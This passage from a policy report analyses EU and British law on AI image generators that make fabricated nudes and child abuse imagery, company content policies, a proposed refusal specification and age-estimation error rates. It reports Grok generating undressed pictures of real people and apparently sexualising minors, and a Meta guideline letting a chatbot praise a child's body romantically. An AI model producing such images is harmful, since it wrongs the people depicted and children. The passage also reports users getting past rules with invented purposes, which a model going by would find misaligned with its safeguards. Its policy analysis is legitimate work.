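3. The provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent them and correct misuse that it has observed or that others have reported.

"Reproducible" presumably excludes a result that nobody can get again. The limit to "foreseeable" results will seldom excuse a provider, since any company would struggle to claim after January 2026 that it hadn't expected users to undress people in generated pictures.

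Most disputes will therefore be about safeguards. The recitals list many familiar ones, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, checking prompts, classifying pictures and detecting abuse by users. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent forbidden pictures or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. The provider must also account for foreseeable attempts to bypass them.

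An obvious objection is that this is too vague for a rule with such large penalties. The AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a large company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking Article 5, but it sets no maximum failure rate. At the 0.52% failure rate that OpenAI measured for sexual prompts with Images 2.5, a million such prompts would produce about 5,200 forbidden pictures. Even if that were the best rate anyone had achieved, lawyers could disagree about whether it counted as "reliable" prevention.

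A fixed failure rate wouldn't solve this by itself, because a company could meet almost any rate by choosing easy test prompts, and a rate that is impressive today may be poor in two years. An agreed test would help more. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so companies must comply before they have its final advice.

A provider risks a fine for producing a forbidden picture, but the ban imposes no penalty for refusing a lawful one. A cautious company may therefore refuse non-realistic artistic nudes and nude pictures of unidentifiable people, even though the recitals say both remain lawful.

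For models that anyone can download, the recitals say that corrective measures must be reasonable given how the developer released the model, and they mention open-source releases. A developer can't recall copies from private computers, so its main opportunity to add safeguards is before release. The developer's responsibility for what people later do with the model will largely depend on how much a user has to change it before the modification counts as "significant".

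The bans also apply to deployers, who use a system under their own authority, but only if they use it for the purpose of making forbidden pictures. An advertising agency that generates one by accident isn't liable. The AI Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people acting in a purely personal capacity, so a man who makes a fake nude at home falls under national criminal law instead.

### The British offences

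The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime to make or supply certain tools. Only part of the Act is in force.

Since 29 June 2026 it has been an offence to make, adapt or supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images", the Act's term for a tool that creates fabricated intimate pictures. A "thing" includes a program or an online service. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published in October, gives police guidance on "nudification tools".

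The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the maker made or supplied the tool for that use. The prosecution doesn't have to prove what the maker privately intended. An app that advertises its ability to undress women plainly qualifies. A general-purpose chatbot is a less clear case, even if thousands of people were using it this way. A prosecutor could argue that a company is supplying such a feature for that use if it keeps offering it after seeing what users do with it. The company would reply that most people want it for something else.

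A defendant can avoid conviction by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown. This seems stricter than the EU's requirement of reasonable and adequate safeguards. But the defence matters only once the prosecution has shown what the tool was for, so a company with an ordinary image generator may never need it.

The British offence is also broader because the English definition of an intimate picture includes pictures of people in underwear. A tool that strips people to their underwear could therefore be illegal in England but lawful under the EU ban.

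A separate offence covers child sexual abuse image-generators. According to the UK Parliament's text of the Act, it will be a crime to make or adapt a thing for creating such images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. The maximum sentence is five years. The ban on possession is important because people can download and keep a model specialised for this purpose without ever publishing a picture. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland the offence extends to tools for making prohibited drawings, but in Scotland it covers only tools for making photographs and pictures that look like photographs.

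The wording "made or adapted for use" suggests that an ordinary image generator isn't illegal just because someone could misuse it. A person has a defence if they received the tool unasked and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they had no reason to suspect what it was. The offence was not yet in force in late August 2026, according to the official text.

If a company commits either offence, a director or senior manager who consented to it or connived at it is guilty too. Someone deciding whether to release a tool may take a possible prison sentence more seriously than a fine that shareholders would pay.

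Since June, the Act has also required platforms and search services to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid report. This duty resembles the American one but extends to pictures that the company has identified as "substantially the same", so a victim may not have to report every cropped copy.

| Rule | Pictures covered | When a maker or supplier is liable | Maximum penalty | Status |
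|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on intimate images | Realistic pictures of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, without consent | The tool is meant for this, or it foreseeably does it and lacks adequate safeguards | €35 million or 7% of turnover | Applied since 2 December 2026 |
| EU ban on CSAM | CSAM, including realistic pictures of imaginary children | The same test | The same | Applied since 2 December 2026 |
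| British offence, intimate images | Realistic intimate pictures of adults, including in underwear | A reasonable person would think the tool was for this, unless the maker took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use | 3 years in prison | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| British offence, child abuse images | Pictures that look like photographs and, outside Scotland, prohibited drawings | The tool was made or adapted for this | 5 years in prison | Not in force in late August 2026 |

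American federal law concentrates on the pictures, and neither the TAKE IT DOWN Act nor Section 1466A makes it an offence merely to supply a generator. The FTC's attempt to treat nudification services as platforms only partly addresses this, because the duty to remove a picture begins only when a victim asks. A company might also claim the protection that federal law gives platforms for what their users post. That argument would be weaker for Grok, because xAI's software drew the pictures and its account posted them.

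Congress would struggle to copy the EU's ban on CSAM generators in full. The ban covers virtual CSAM even when it isn't obscene, and in 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a similar ban on the pictures themselves. A law against tools that fabricate nudes of real adults would probably be easier to defend, since it would protect identifiable people.

### Testing for pictures that are illegal to make

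The natural way to test whether a generator will produce something is to ask for it. But a tester who asks for CSAM and gets it may have committed a serious crime, because English law treats even saving such a picture as making it.

In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, acknowledged that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test whether a model can produce CSAM, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images. Without such tests, developers can't tell when their safeguards fail or whether a repair has worked. This makes the EU's standard harder to meet, because a provider is supposed to have safeguards that demonstrably work.

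The difficulty is much smaller for intimate pictures of adults. A company can run the test with photographs of adult volunteers, and if they freely agree, nobody has made an intimate picture without consent. Children can't give permission, and in Britain an intimate picture of a child is illegal even if the child is imaginary.

Companies can send a forbidden prompt to the prompt check alone, without running the generator, and see whether the check refuses it. But this leaves the rest of the system untested, and in OpenAI's trial of Images 2.0, the prompt check missed many pictures that the image check caught.

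The Crime and Policing Act lets the Home Secretary or another secretary of state make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences, including making indecent pictures of children, creating intimate images of adults without consent and possessing a child abuse image-generator. The government can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it and withdraw it. This power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but testers have no defence under it until ministers have made the regulations and authorised them.

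The list doesn't include the offence of making or supplying nudification tools. Someone who only asks an existing generator for pictures doesn't need protection from that offence, but a researcher who adapts a model to find out how easily others could turn it into a nudification tool might need that protection. Without it, the researcher would have to rely on having taken all reasonable steps to prevent misuse.

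Some objections to letting companies make this material are reasonable. Staff would have to look at it, files might leak, and an offender could take the job to get access to it. These risks justify strict conditions and secure premises more than a complete ban on testing. The moral arguments against virtual CSAM also have little force here, because they mostly concern people enjoying the pictures or the effects of circulating them, and a tester who deletes a picture of an imaginary child does neither. Using a real child's photograph would be different, because the child has an interest in nobody making such a picture, whatever its purpose.

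The EU largely leaves the question to its member states. The ban on CSAM generators doesn't apply where national law provides a "without right" defence, meaning that the person had lawful authority to act. The recitals give the example of testing whether a system complies with the ban. This shows that EU lawmakers approve of such tests, but a company still needs a defence under the criminal law of the country where it works.

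American law gives testers less protection, because Section 1466A has no exception for testing. Its defence for possessing one or two pictures wouldn't help a company that produced thousands of them to measure a failure rate. *Anderegg* protects possession at home, so it wouldn't help a laboratory. A company might argue that pictures it made for a serious scientific purpose aren't obscene, but its staff would face at least five years in prison if that argument failed.

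## Writing the rule: published policies and a worked specification

A company that wants to stop its generator from making fabricated nudes must first write a rule that defines them. The engineers who train the model and the staff who review flagged accounts both work from that rule, and it is usually the only part of the safeguards that users can read. The large companies' published rules are similar on children and on sexual pictures of real adults, but differ most on sexual pictures of imagined adults.

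### What the companies forbid

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, bans sexual content involving minors, "whether fictional or real". This is the only category of content that OpenAI prohibits in every circumstance, even when the user supplied the original material. The models may still discuss the subject without graphic detail, for instance in sex education. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which apply to users rather than models, ban CSAM "whether or not any portion is AI generated".

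Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* rule out anything that exploits or sexualises children. xAI's policy, now published under the name SpaceXSI, bans "sexualizing or exploiting children" (SpaceXSI, 2026). None of these rules mentions drawings. OpenAI's word "fictional" must cover them, since the company applies its rule even to written stories, which are less like photographs than drawings are. xAI's wording is less clear, because a user could argue that a cartoon character isn't a child. A company that intends to refuse sexualised drawings of children should say so in its policy.

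All of these companies also ban non-consensual intimate images, but the wording affects what each ban covers. xAI's policy of January 2025 banned "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner". A woman in a bikini isn't obviously pornographic, so many of the pictures that Grok posted a year later may not have broken that rule. The 2026 version adds a ban on "undressing or nudifying real persons", which fits what users did much better. Better wording alone wouldn't have been enough, because the old policy also banned sexualising children, and Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported that Grok had apparently broken that ban.

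The *Content Policy* of Luma AI, another company with a hosted generator, allows a sexualised picture of a real person only with "explicit, freely given, and documented consent". xAI lists no exception for consent. Consent makes little difference at OpenAI and Google, because both generally refuse pornography anyway.

The written rules on ordinary edits are surprisingly strict. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) forbids users to edit a picture of any real individual without that person's explicit consent. Taken literally, this means users can't brighten a wedding photograph without the consent of everyone in it. The company's 2026 policies are narrower and ban using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page, lists using someone's image without consent as a privacy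 violation. When almost every user breaks a rule, it is little help in predicting which edits the company will refuse.

Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, its generator could often draw public figures from their names, and those who objected could opt out by filling in a form. This wrongly puts the burden on an actress, who has to learn about the form before she can stop anything. It also gives too much protection to a president, who could use the form to avoid caricature. xAI bans portraying someone "in a false light". Nearly all political satire gives a false impression of somebody, so the ban is too broad if it leaves out the American legal test that the false impression must be highly offensive.

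Meta's *How to create images and videos of yourself or others* explains that users of its AI apps can choose who may create pictures of them, receive a notification, and can delete the result. This works well for people who have an account but does not protect a colleague who has never opened one.

Developers of downloadable models put their rules in a licence. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bans creating content that exploits children, and Meta's policy for Chameleon, an earlier model, also bans pornography. The public versions of both models produce only text, but a licence for an image generator works the same way. The developer can take legal action against someone who breaks the licence, but will rarely find out about violations.

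| Provider | Sexual pictures of apparent minors | Erotic pictures of imagined adults | Sexual pictures of real adults | Other pictures of real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Banned, fictional or real | Banned, except in artistic, scientific, news and similar contexts | Banned | No confusing use of a likeness without consent. In 2025, edits needed consent and public figures could opt out |
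| Google | Banned | Banned, with possible exceptions for art, education, science and documentary | Banned | No deceptive impersonation, and no use of someone's image without consent |
| xAI | Banned, but imaginary children are not mentioned | No rule in the policy | Banned | No deceptive impersonation, defamation or false light |
| Meta | Banned in the Llama 4 licence | Pornography banned in the Chameleon licence | Pornography banned in the Chameleon licence | Users of its AI apps choose who may create pictures of them |

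### Two companies and the imagined adult

On 14 January 2026, during the Grok scandal, Elon Musk wrote that with adult settings switched on, Grok should allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans (not real ones)". Newswav (2026) reports that he compared this limit to R-rated films on Apple TV, called it the de facto standard in America, and said it would vary with each country's laws.

Much of this is sensible. The rule allows what harms nobody and forbids what would wrong a particular person, and software can recognise upper-body nudity more easily than eroticism. The comparison with films is weaker, because an actress in an R-rated film is a real person who agreed to the scene, and the people who rated the film watched all of it. A generator has to establish that the woman is imaginary from one request, and that she looks adult from one picture.

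The rule also poorly described what Grok did, since its app and website could still make far more explicit pictures. The policy that took effect in August has no rule on imagined adults, so a user who wants to know the limit has to find an old post by Musk.

OpenAI has gone back and forth on sexual material. The first Model Spec, published in May 2024, said the company was exploring whether to allow such material in age-appropriate contexts. After newspapers reported that it might permit pornography, a spokesperson said the company had "no intention to create AI-generated pornography". *Reason* suggested that the confusion arose because pornography is notoriously hard to define. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would allow erotica for adults, and its chief executive defended the decision by saying that the company is not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam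 Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

The company dropped the plan in March 2026. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) gives two main reasons: the Grok scandal had alarmed investors, and OpenAI's software for predicting users' ages was wrong more than 10% of the time. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that the project still had no launch date in September. Both reasons are doubts about whether a company can offer erotica about imagined adults without also supplying it to children or producing pictures of real people, not moral objections to the erotica itself.

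### A model specification

The table below is one possible content specification for a hosted, general-purpose generator. "Sexual" again means intended to arouse. The fourth column gives the reason for each refusal: a wrong to someone, a causal risk, a legal duty, or uncertainty about which kind of picture it is.

| Picture | Default | Exception | Ground for refusing | Do reasonable positions differ? |
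|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined person of any age, not nude or sexual | Make | None | None | No |
| Imagined adult, nude but not sexual | Make | Refuse if the person might be a child | None, if the person is plainly adult | Slightly |
| Imagined adult, sexual | Make only for adults who have switched it on | Refuse where local law forbids it | Uncertainty about the user's age and whether the person is real | **Yes** |
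| Imagined adult who appears to refuse sex | Refuse | A non-explicit scene for art, news or education | Causal risk, which is disputed | **Yes** |
| Apparent child, sexual, realistic | Refuse | None | Legal duty, and the causal risk of hiding real victims | No |
| Apparent child, sexual, drawn | Refuse | None, but a non-sexual scene about abuse is allowed | Legal duty in many countries, and a disputed causal risk | **Yes** |
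| Imagined person of unclear age, sexual | Refuse | None | Uncertainty about apparent age | **Yes**, for drawings |
| Real child, sexual, in any style | Refuse | None | Wrong to the child, and legal duty | No |
| Real adult, nude or sexual, in any style | Refuse | Proof that the person agreed | Wrong to the person, legal duty, and uncertainty about consent | Only on the exception |
| Real adult, undressed to swimwear or underwear | Refuse | The person agreed, as in a shop's fitting tool | Wrong to the person, and uncertainty about consent | Slightly |
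| Real person, ordinary edit | Make | Refuse if the request shows an aim to harass | None | No |
| Public figure, obvious satire, not sexual | Make | None | None | No |
| Real person in a realistic false event | Refuse if people would believe it and it could do serious damage | News or teaching about fakes, with a clear label | Wrong to the person, and the causal risk of deception | **Yes** |

The grounds for a refusal determine which changes in circumstances could alter it. If a refusal depends only on a legal duty, the company can drop it when the law is repealed. The company could strengthen or drop a refusal based on a causal risk if the evidence improves, and relax one based on uncertainty if the software improves. None of these changes would make it acceptable to produce a nude image of a woman without her consent.

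Many social media platforms still expect victims to show that they didn't consent. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people post, recommended that when a sexualised impersonation of a real person is AI-generated, Meta should instead treat that as a sign that the person didn't consent. The table applies the same presumption before the picture is made, which places no burden on the victim.

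### The rows in dispute

The best case for allowing sexual drawings of apparent children is that they depict no real person, that police seldom mistake them for images of real children, and that almost no research supports the claim that they lead to abuse. Some drawing styles also give adults large eyes and small bodies, so a strict rule will block many characters whom authors and readers consider grown women.

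On the other side, Patridge's argument applies to any picture whose appeal is that its subject is a child, and a company that makes such a picture is responsible for its part in it. A host can't tell whether the drawing is for a serious book. For a host with staff or customers in Britain, Canada or the United States, the legal risk is probably reason enough to refuse explicit pictures. The remaining disagreement is over figures of unclear age and non-explicit scenes, where artists have the most to lose from a refusal.

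The argument for allowing sexual pictures is stronger when the adults are imagined, because the moral objections barely apply if everyone shown is plainly adult and willing. A company that refuses such a picture is restricting adult users for reasons of taste or to please investors, and may send them to a generator with no safeguards against pictures of real people.

The best argument for refusing all erotic pictures is that fewer non-consensual ones get through by mistake. Suppose users make a million requests for erotic pictures of supposedly imagined adults, and 1% are really attempts to depict someone they know. A company whose identity check misses 5% of those 10,000 attempts produces 500 non-consensual intimate images. A company that refuses all erotic pictures only has to detect that a picture is sexual, which is much easier. If its checks miss 0.5% of the attempts, it produces 50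 such images, but it also refuses the other 990,000 requests, nearly all of them harmless.

Errors about users' ages add to this. If one in ten of a million teenage users passed as an adult, 100,000 could make sexual pictures. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) says that when the company isn't confident of someone's age, it treats them as under 18 until they verify it. Most mistakes then inconvenience adults. A company that can do neither check well can reasonably refuse this whole category for now, so long as it gives that reason and doesn't call its users immoral.

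OpenAI and Google both specifically prohibit pictures of sexual violence, with exceptions for context. The case for refusing is that such pictures may teach viewers to find domination exciting, as Levy and Eaton argue. But this effect is unproven, and painters and film-makers have shown rape for centuries to condemn it. Allowing non-explicit scenes would give such artists most of what they need.

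The row on false events is disputed because the same picture can be a joke or a fraud. Refusing every realistic picture of a politician protects powerful people from ridicule, but allowing them all may help deceive voters just before an election. A sensible rule would depend on whether people would believe the picture and how much damage it could do before anyone corrects it.

### Absolute rules and weighed ones

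OpenAI uses both absolute rules, which apply whatever the user's reason, and weighed rules, whose outcome depends on the context. It gives the ban on sexual content involving minors "root" authority, so neither a user nor a developer building on the model can override it. Its rule on erotica has exceptions for science, history, news and art.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) points out that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or what will happen to its output. This is a good argument for absolute rules, especially when legitimate exceptions are rare and mistakes are serious. Users can get around a weighed rule with a convincing story. If a model will make an otherwise forbidden picture for someone who claims to be writing a medical textbook, people who aren't writing one will make the same claim.

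Careful definitions prevent many of the absurd refusals that absolute rules are usually criticized for. A diagram of puberty in a school textbook isn't sexual, so the ban doesn't apply to it and nobody has to argue for an exception. The company weighs such cases once, when it decides what "sexual" means, instead of every time someone asks for a picture.

A rule on nudity in pictures of imagined adults has to take context into account, but the exception should depend as far as possible on what the picture shows. A labelled cross-section of the pelvis looks medical whoever asked for it, and a user can't make a close-up in a pornographic style educational by calling it that.

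Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic reasons, or when substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. The clause refers to all the policies above it, including the one on child sexual abuse. Google surely doesn't intend to excuse such pictures as art, but the wording would allow this. Absolute rules should be in a separate list to which no general exception applies.

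Worked examples help too. OpenAI pairs an acceptable answer with an unacceptable one, preferably for a request close to the boundary. In one Model Spec example, the user asks for a story about a school pupil and a teacher having sex. The model should refuse, then offer a non-sexual story about the psychological and legal consequences. An image generator could make a similar offer, such as a picture of the pupil sitting alone outside the headteacher's office.

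But staff and models may follow a bad example instead of the rule it was meant to explain. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* describes an internal Meta document whose examples allowed a chatbot to praise a young child's body in romantic language. Someone who had read only Meta's policies would not have expected these examples, which Meta said were erroneous, contradicted the policies and had been removed.

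Users need examples as well. In *Content policy clarification*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Julie asked whether, with parents' permission, she could sell a service that turns photographs of children into innocent illustrations. She was told that Google doesn't approve individual uses. The model specification allows this as an ordinary edit, and a published example would have made that clear to her.

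### One rule or rules by country

Laws differ so much that no single rule can match them all. The SpaceXSI policy bans content that is illegal "in the relevant jurisdiction" without defining the phrase. If a man in Texas makes a fake intimate picture of a woman in London, on a computer in a third country, any of the three could be the relevant jurisdiction.

X took a similar approach in January 2026, when it announced that it would block pictures of real people in bikinis and underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". Local law is a poor basis for the rule. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't cover pictures of people in either garment, and it is unclear whether English law covers swimwear, so a company that blocked only what the law prohibits would block very little. The woman's complaint also doesn't depend on where the user lives.

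The grounds for refusal in the model specification suggest a better division. A company should refuse everywhere if a picture wrongs someone, but if the only ground is a legal duty, it can limit the refusal to places where that duty exists. A fabricated nude of a colleague is forbidden worldwide, while the rule for an erotic picture of an imagined adult can depend on the user's country. The table forbids sexual drawings of apparent children everywhere because the moral objection to them applies in every country, though a company that rejected that objection could vary the rule.

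Meta appears to combine the two methods. According to Somantix Ledger, a newsletter on terms-of-service changes, the company split its AI terms into versions for Britain, Brazil, the European Economic Area and everywhere else. At the same time, it copied six prohibitions from the EU's AI Act into its worldwide policy. Companies may find it cheaper to apply a strict law everywhere than to work out which users it protects.

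Country rules can also be much broader than they need to be. In *VEO 3.1 safety reasons explanation*, a complaint about Google's video generator, a reply to matstops says that developers in the EU, Britain, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa may generate adults but not children. This blocks sexual pictures of children, but also harmless uses such as a cartoon about a birthday party. The restriction is easy to enforce because the software only has to detect whether a child is present. A rule against sexualising children would require a harder judgment, but it would allow nearly everything people legitimately want to make.

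If a company varies its rules by jurisdiction, it should tell the user. OpenAI requires its models to state what kind of information they have left out because of local law, and why. An artist who is told that a refusal is due to British law, instead of just "I can't help with that", can change the drawing or complain to a legislator.

### The request and the result

Google's guidelines for Gemini cover what the app produces, while its Prohibited Use Policy covers what users try to do. A specification for pictures needs to address both, because each contains information the other lacks.

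For a sexual picture of an imagined adult, the host should check the request for whether anyone real is involved and the result for whether the person is plainly adult. The request is better evidence of whether the user means to show a real person, because a prompt that describes a neighbour, or an uploaded photograph of her, reveals a connection that nobody could see in the finished picture. How old an imagined person looks is better judged from the result, since a user can write "aged 25" and receive a figure who looks 14.

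Judging only the request also leads to needless refusals. In *Request allowlist access for Veo person generation (minors)*, a film-maker complains that Google's filter blocked an invented child in a claymation-style short, giving "Child" as the category. Nothing in the post suggests that the scene was sexual, and a check on the finished video could have confirmed that it wasn't.

A stated purpose can make an innocent picture unacceptable. OpenAI tells its models to refuse when a user reveals an illicit aim, even if they would otherwise have helped. A picture of a colleague asleep at her desk is harmless, but the host should refuse a user who says he wants to use it to get her sacked. The Model Spec also tells the model never to question users about their intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. Asking about consent is different, because the answer concerns another person's rights.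 Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* reports that people who upload photographs to OpenAI's video generator must first attest that the people shown have agreed. Some will lie, but a false attestation gives the company a clear reason to close their accounts.

An unacceptable picture produced from an acceptable request is a generator error. Someone who asks for a beach scene and gets an unwanted nude should receive a new beach scene, and the nude shouldn't count against their account. A request for a sexual picture of a child is a violation even if the generator produces a landscape.

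### Two borderline requests

A novelist asks for a manga-style book cover showing her heroine, a 300-year-old sorceress, bathing in a lake. The sorceress is imaginary, so consent isn't an issue. Bathing isn't necessarily sexual, and the table allows non-sexual nudity, so the request passes if the figure is plainly adult.

The generator then draws someone whom many viewers would take for a teenager. Only her apparent age counts, whatever her stated age. The exception for non-sexual nudity doesn't cover anyone who might be a child, so the host should withhold this picture. It should still help with the project, either by drawing the sorceress with an unmistakably adult face and body or by putting her in a robe beside the lake. Neither change would damage most novels. Someone who thinks drawings should be free of such rules would release the first version, but possessing it might still be a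 crime in London if a court found it pornographic.

In the second request, a woman who has had a mastectomy uploads a photograph of her chest and asks how she might look after reconstructive surgery. The purpose is medical, not sexual, but the table forbids any nude of a real adult without proof that the person agreed. Making the picture wrongs nobody if the photograph is hers, but if she is lying, the company would be fabricating intimate parts of someone who never agreed, and the picture would look the same either way.

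The decision should depend on whether the company can check that the user is the person in the photograph, because a liar could also claim a medical purpose. This is harder to check if the photograph doesn't include her face. A surgeon's own software can rely on the clinic's records and should make the picture. A general-purpose generator without a reliable check should refuse and explain that it can't confirm consent. It should offer an illustration of an imagined patient instead, though this is a real loss to her because she wanted to see her own body.

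## Deciding whether an imagined person looks like a child

An imagined person has no real age, so a company that bans sexual pictures of children has to decide which imagined people count as children. It could go by the age the user states in the prompt, the intention shown by the whole request, or how old the person looks in the finished picture.

### Stated age, intention and impression

A stated age is the easiest test to apply, because software only has to find a number in the prompt. But it should only count as a reason to refuse a request. Asking for a sexual picture of a 15-year-old breaks the rule, while "aged 25" is very little evidence that the person in the picture will look like an adult, because anyone can type it to get around the rule.

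An age stated in the prompt also has little to do with the reasons for the rule. A police analyst who finds the picture online sees what looks like a child and can't see the prompt. An adult who uses the picture for grooming won't show the prompt to his victim.

To judge a user's intention, the host has to read the whole request, not only the stated age. If a prompt gives an adult age but describes a childlike figure, the description is better evidence of what the user wants, and the host should refuse before the generator draws anything. Intention is also the fairest basis for penalising an account. But the host still has to withhold a picture if the person in it looks like a child by accident, so it also needs a test of the result.

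In English law, the *Protection of Children Act 1978* treats a realistic picture as showing a child if that is the "predominant impression", even if some of the physical characteristics are an adult's. A defendant therefore can't rely on one mature feature to argue that the whole figure is an adult. The test concerns what the picture conveys, so its maker can't escape it just by declaring that the figure is 25.

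The Act doesn't specify whose impression counts. A jury decides at trial, but a company has to predict what viewers will think, and they often disagree. The legal test is also too lenient for a company to copy. If four viewers in ten think a figure is a child, the predominant impression may still be of an adult, and a court should hesitate to send anyone to prison over the picture. A refusal carries no such penalty, so a company can reasonably refuse when a much smaller share of viewers would see a child.

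### Stylised characters and young-looking adults

Impressions of age are least reliable for drawings in styles that give adults childlike faces. In these styles, readers tell a woman of 30 from a girl of 14 by height, build, clothes or occupation. Someone who knows the style will judge age better than someone who doesn't.

A company can ask that a character in a sexual drawing look adult to ordinary viewers as well as to fans of the style, because the picture can reach people who have never seen the style before. Artists can usually do this through build and proportions without giving up the style. The British offence for drawings uses nearly the same test as the offence for realistic pictures, so a tail or pointed ears doesn't exempt a childlike figure.

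Many real women of 25 look 17, so a user might also object that his picture shows a woman like that. If the picture were a photograph of a real woman, her passport could prove her age, but an imagined woman is 25 only because the user says so.

A clumsy rule can insult real adults by treating their bodies as childish. A short or slight woman doesn't look like a child if her face, posture and proportions are plainly an adult's. Judging the predominant impression helps avoid this mistake, because no single feature, youthful or adult, should decide whether someone looks like a child.

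### How well software estimates age

An age estimator estimates an age in years from a picture of a face. Developers usually train it on many photographs of people whose ages they know, adjusting the software to reduce the errors in its estimates. Testers then run it on photographs of other people. The usual score is the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between the estimated and actual ages, whether the estimates were too high or too low.

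The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a continuing test of age-estimation algorithms that any developer can enter. The August 2025 update of *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) gives results for 33 algorithms. On immigration-office photographs of people aged 18 to 24, the best algorithm was wrong by 2.2 years on average and the worst by 5.9, with a median of 3.2.

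For a child-safety rule, the software's average error matters less than how often it mistakes a child for an adult. Shops that sell alcohol face a similar problem, and many ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification. When Hanaoka and colleagues applied a cut-off of 25 to the immigration-office photographs, the median algorithm let through 7.8% of 17-year-olds and 1.7% of 14-year-olds. The best algorithm let through 1.9% of the 17-year-olds and the worst 52%. With a cut-off of 28, the median for 17-year-olds fell to 2.3%.

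Age-estimation software has improved since 2014, when NIST found that a 17-year-old had a 29% chance of passing for 21 with the most accurate algorithm. Some developers have submitted software that checks only whether a person is over a given age, but it did no better than estimating the age and comparing it with the limit.

Error rates differ by sex and region of birth, which NIST uses as a rough proxy for ethnicity. The table shows how often three of the algorithms judged a 17-year-old in each group to be 25 or older.

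| 17-year-olds | Regula | Yoti (version 003) | Neurotechnology (version 001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls, East Africa | 7% | 11% | 8% |
| Girls, East Asia | 1.3% | 12% | 26% |
| Girls, Eastern Europe | 2% | 5% | 14% |
| Boys, East Africa | 0.3% | 1.2% | 12% |
| Boys, East Asia | 0.2% | 2% | 37% |
| Boys, Eastern Europe | 0% | 0.6% | 6% |

Most of the algorithms mistook girls for adults more often than they did boys, though Neurotechnology's made this mistake more often with boys among East Africans and East Asians. The higher error rate for girls is a problem for image generators because nearly all the children in the synthetic abuse images that the IWF assessed in 2025 were girls. A company that picks a cut-off from the average error rate could therefore be giving the weakest protection to girls, who need it most.

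### From photographs to generated faces

NIST used only photographs of real people, so its error rates don't transfer directly to generated pictures. The rates may be too pessimistic in one respect, because NIST checks each estimate against the person's date of birth. If a 17-year-old looks 25 to everybody, NIST's test counts an estimate of 25 as an error, but the same estimate would be correct for an imagined person who looks that age to everybody.

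In other respects the NIST figures are probably too optimistic. NIST's immigration-office photographs show a single face from the front against a plain background, while a generated figure may be far away and turning from the viewer. NIST says its border-crossing photographs, which officers take with a webcam, often have awkward head angles and poor lighting. For people aged 18 to 24, version 003 of Yoti's algorithm had an average error of 4.3 years on these photographs, compared with 2.4 years on police mugshots. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* reports that NIST now also highlights how error varies with the number of pixels between a person's pupils. This should help a company judge how far to trust an age estimate for a small face in a full-length picture.

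Generators can also produce combinations that rarely occur in photographs, such as an elderly man's features with a child's flawless skin. An age estimator trained on real faces may give unpredictable results for these images, and drawings differ even more from its training data.

A face-only estimator also ignores the body, clothes and setting, which strongly affect how old a figure looks. A general model that interprets the whole picture can use them. AI Forensics used one such model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to judge the apparent ages of people in Grok's pictures. But these models need testing too, because they can mistake a teacher for a pupil when the background shows a school.

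The natural way to test the software is to show generated pictures to a panel of people and compare its age estimates with theirs. The spread of the panel's answers matters as well as the average. If the average guess for a figure is 21 but a fifth of the panel guesses under 18, the company should treat the figure's age as doubtful.

Unlike most tests of safeguards against CSAM, this test can be legal almost everywhere, because the panel can judge ordinary, clothed portraits. Its results would leave some doubt about how well the software judges sexual pictures, where clothing gives fewer clues, but they would be much more useful than results from visa photographs.

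### What the makers of generators have published

The newest reports on image generators contain very little about telling minors from adults. OpenAI's system card for Images 2.5 (September 2026) mentions running several sets of evaluations on high-risk categories involving minors but gives no results for them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (June 2026) lists child sexual abuse among the things its safety policies aim to prevent but gives no detection rate, and neither does OpenAI's April card for Images 2.0.

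OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), which covers a video generator, also gives no rate for detecting minors. Its results for sexual content concern adults. When no real person's likeness was involved, the safeguards blocked 96% of forbidden videos and wrongly blocked 3.8% of permitted ones.

The most recent of these cards with a figure for minors dates from March 2025. OpenAI tested software that sorted nearly 4,000 images into photorealistic children, photorealistic adults, and pictures with no photorealistic person. Images showing both a child and an adult counted as "child". The software recognised 97% of the children and 78% of the adults, but only 80% of the images it labelled as children belonged in that category. OpenAI had tuned it to label borderline cases as children, and warned that it might misclassify younger-looking adults.

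OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) gives a fuller breakdown for an earlier classifier. The company wanted to flag realistic children but allow non-sexual cartoons and sketches of them, so the correct label for a drawing of a child was "not child".

| Type of image | Number tested | Flagged as a child | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
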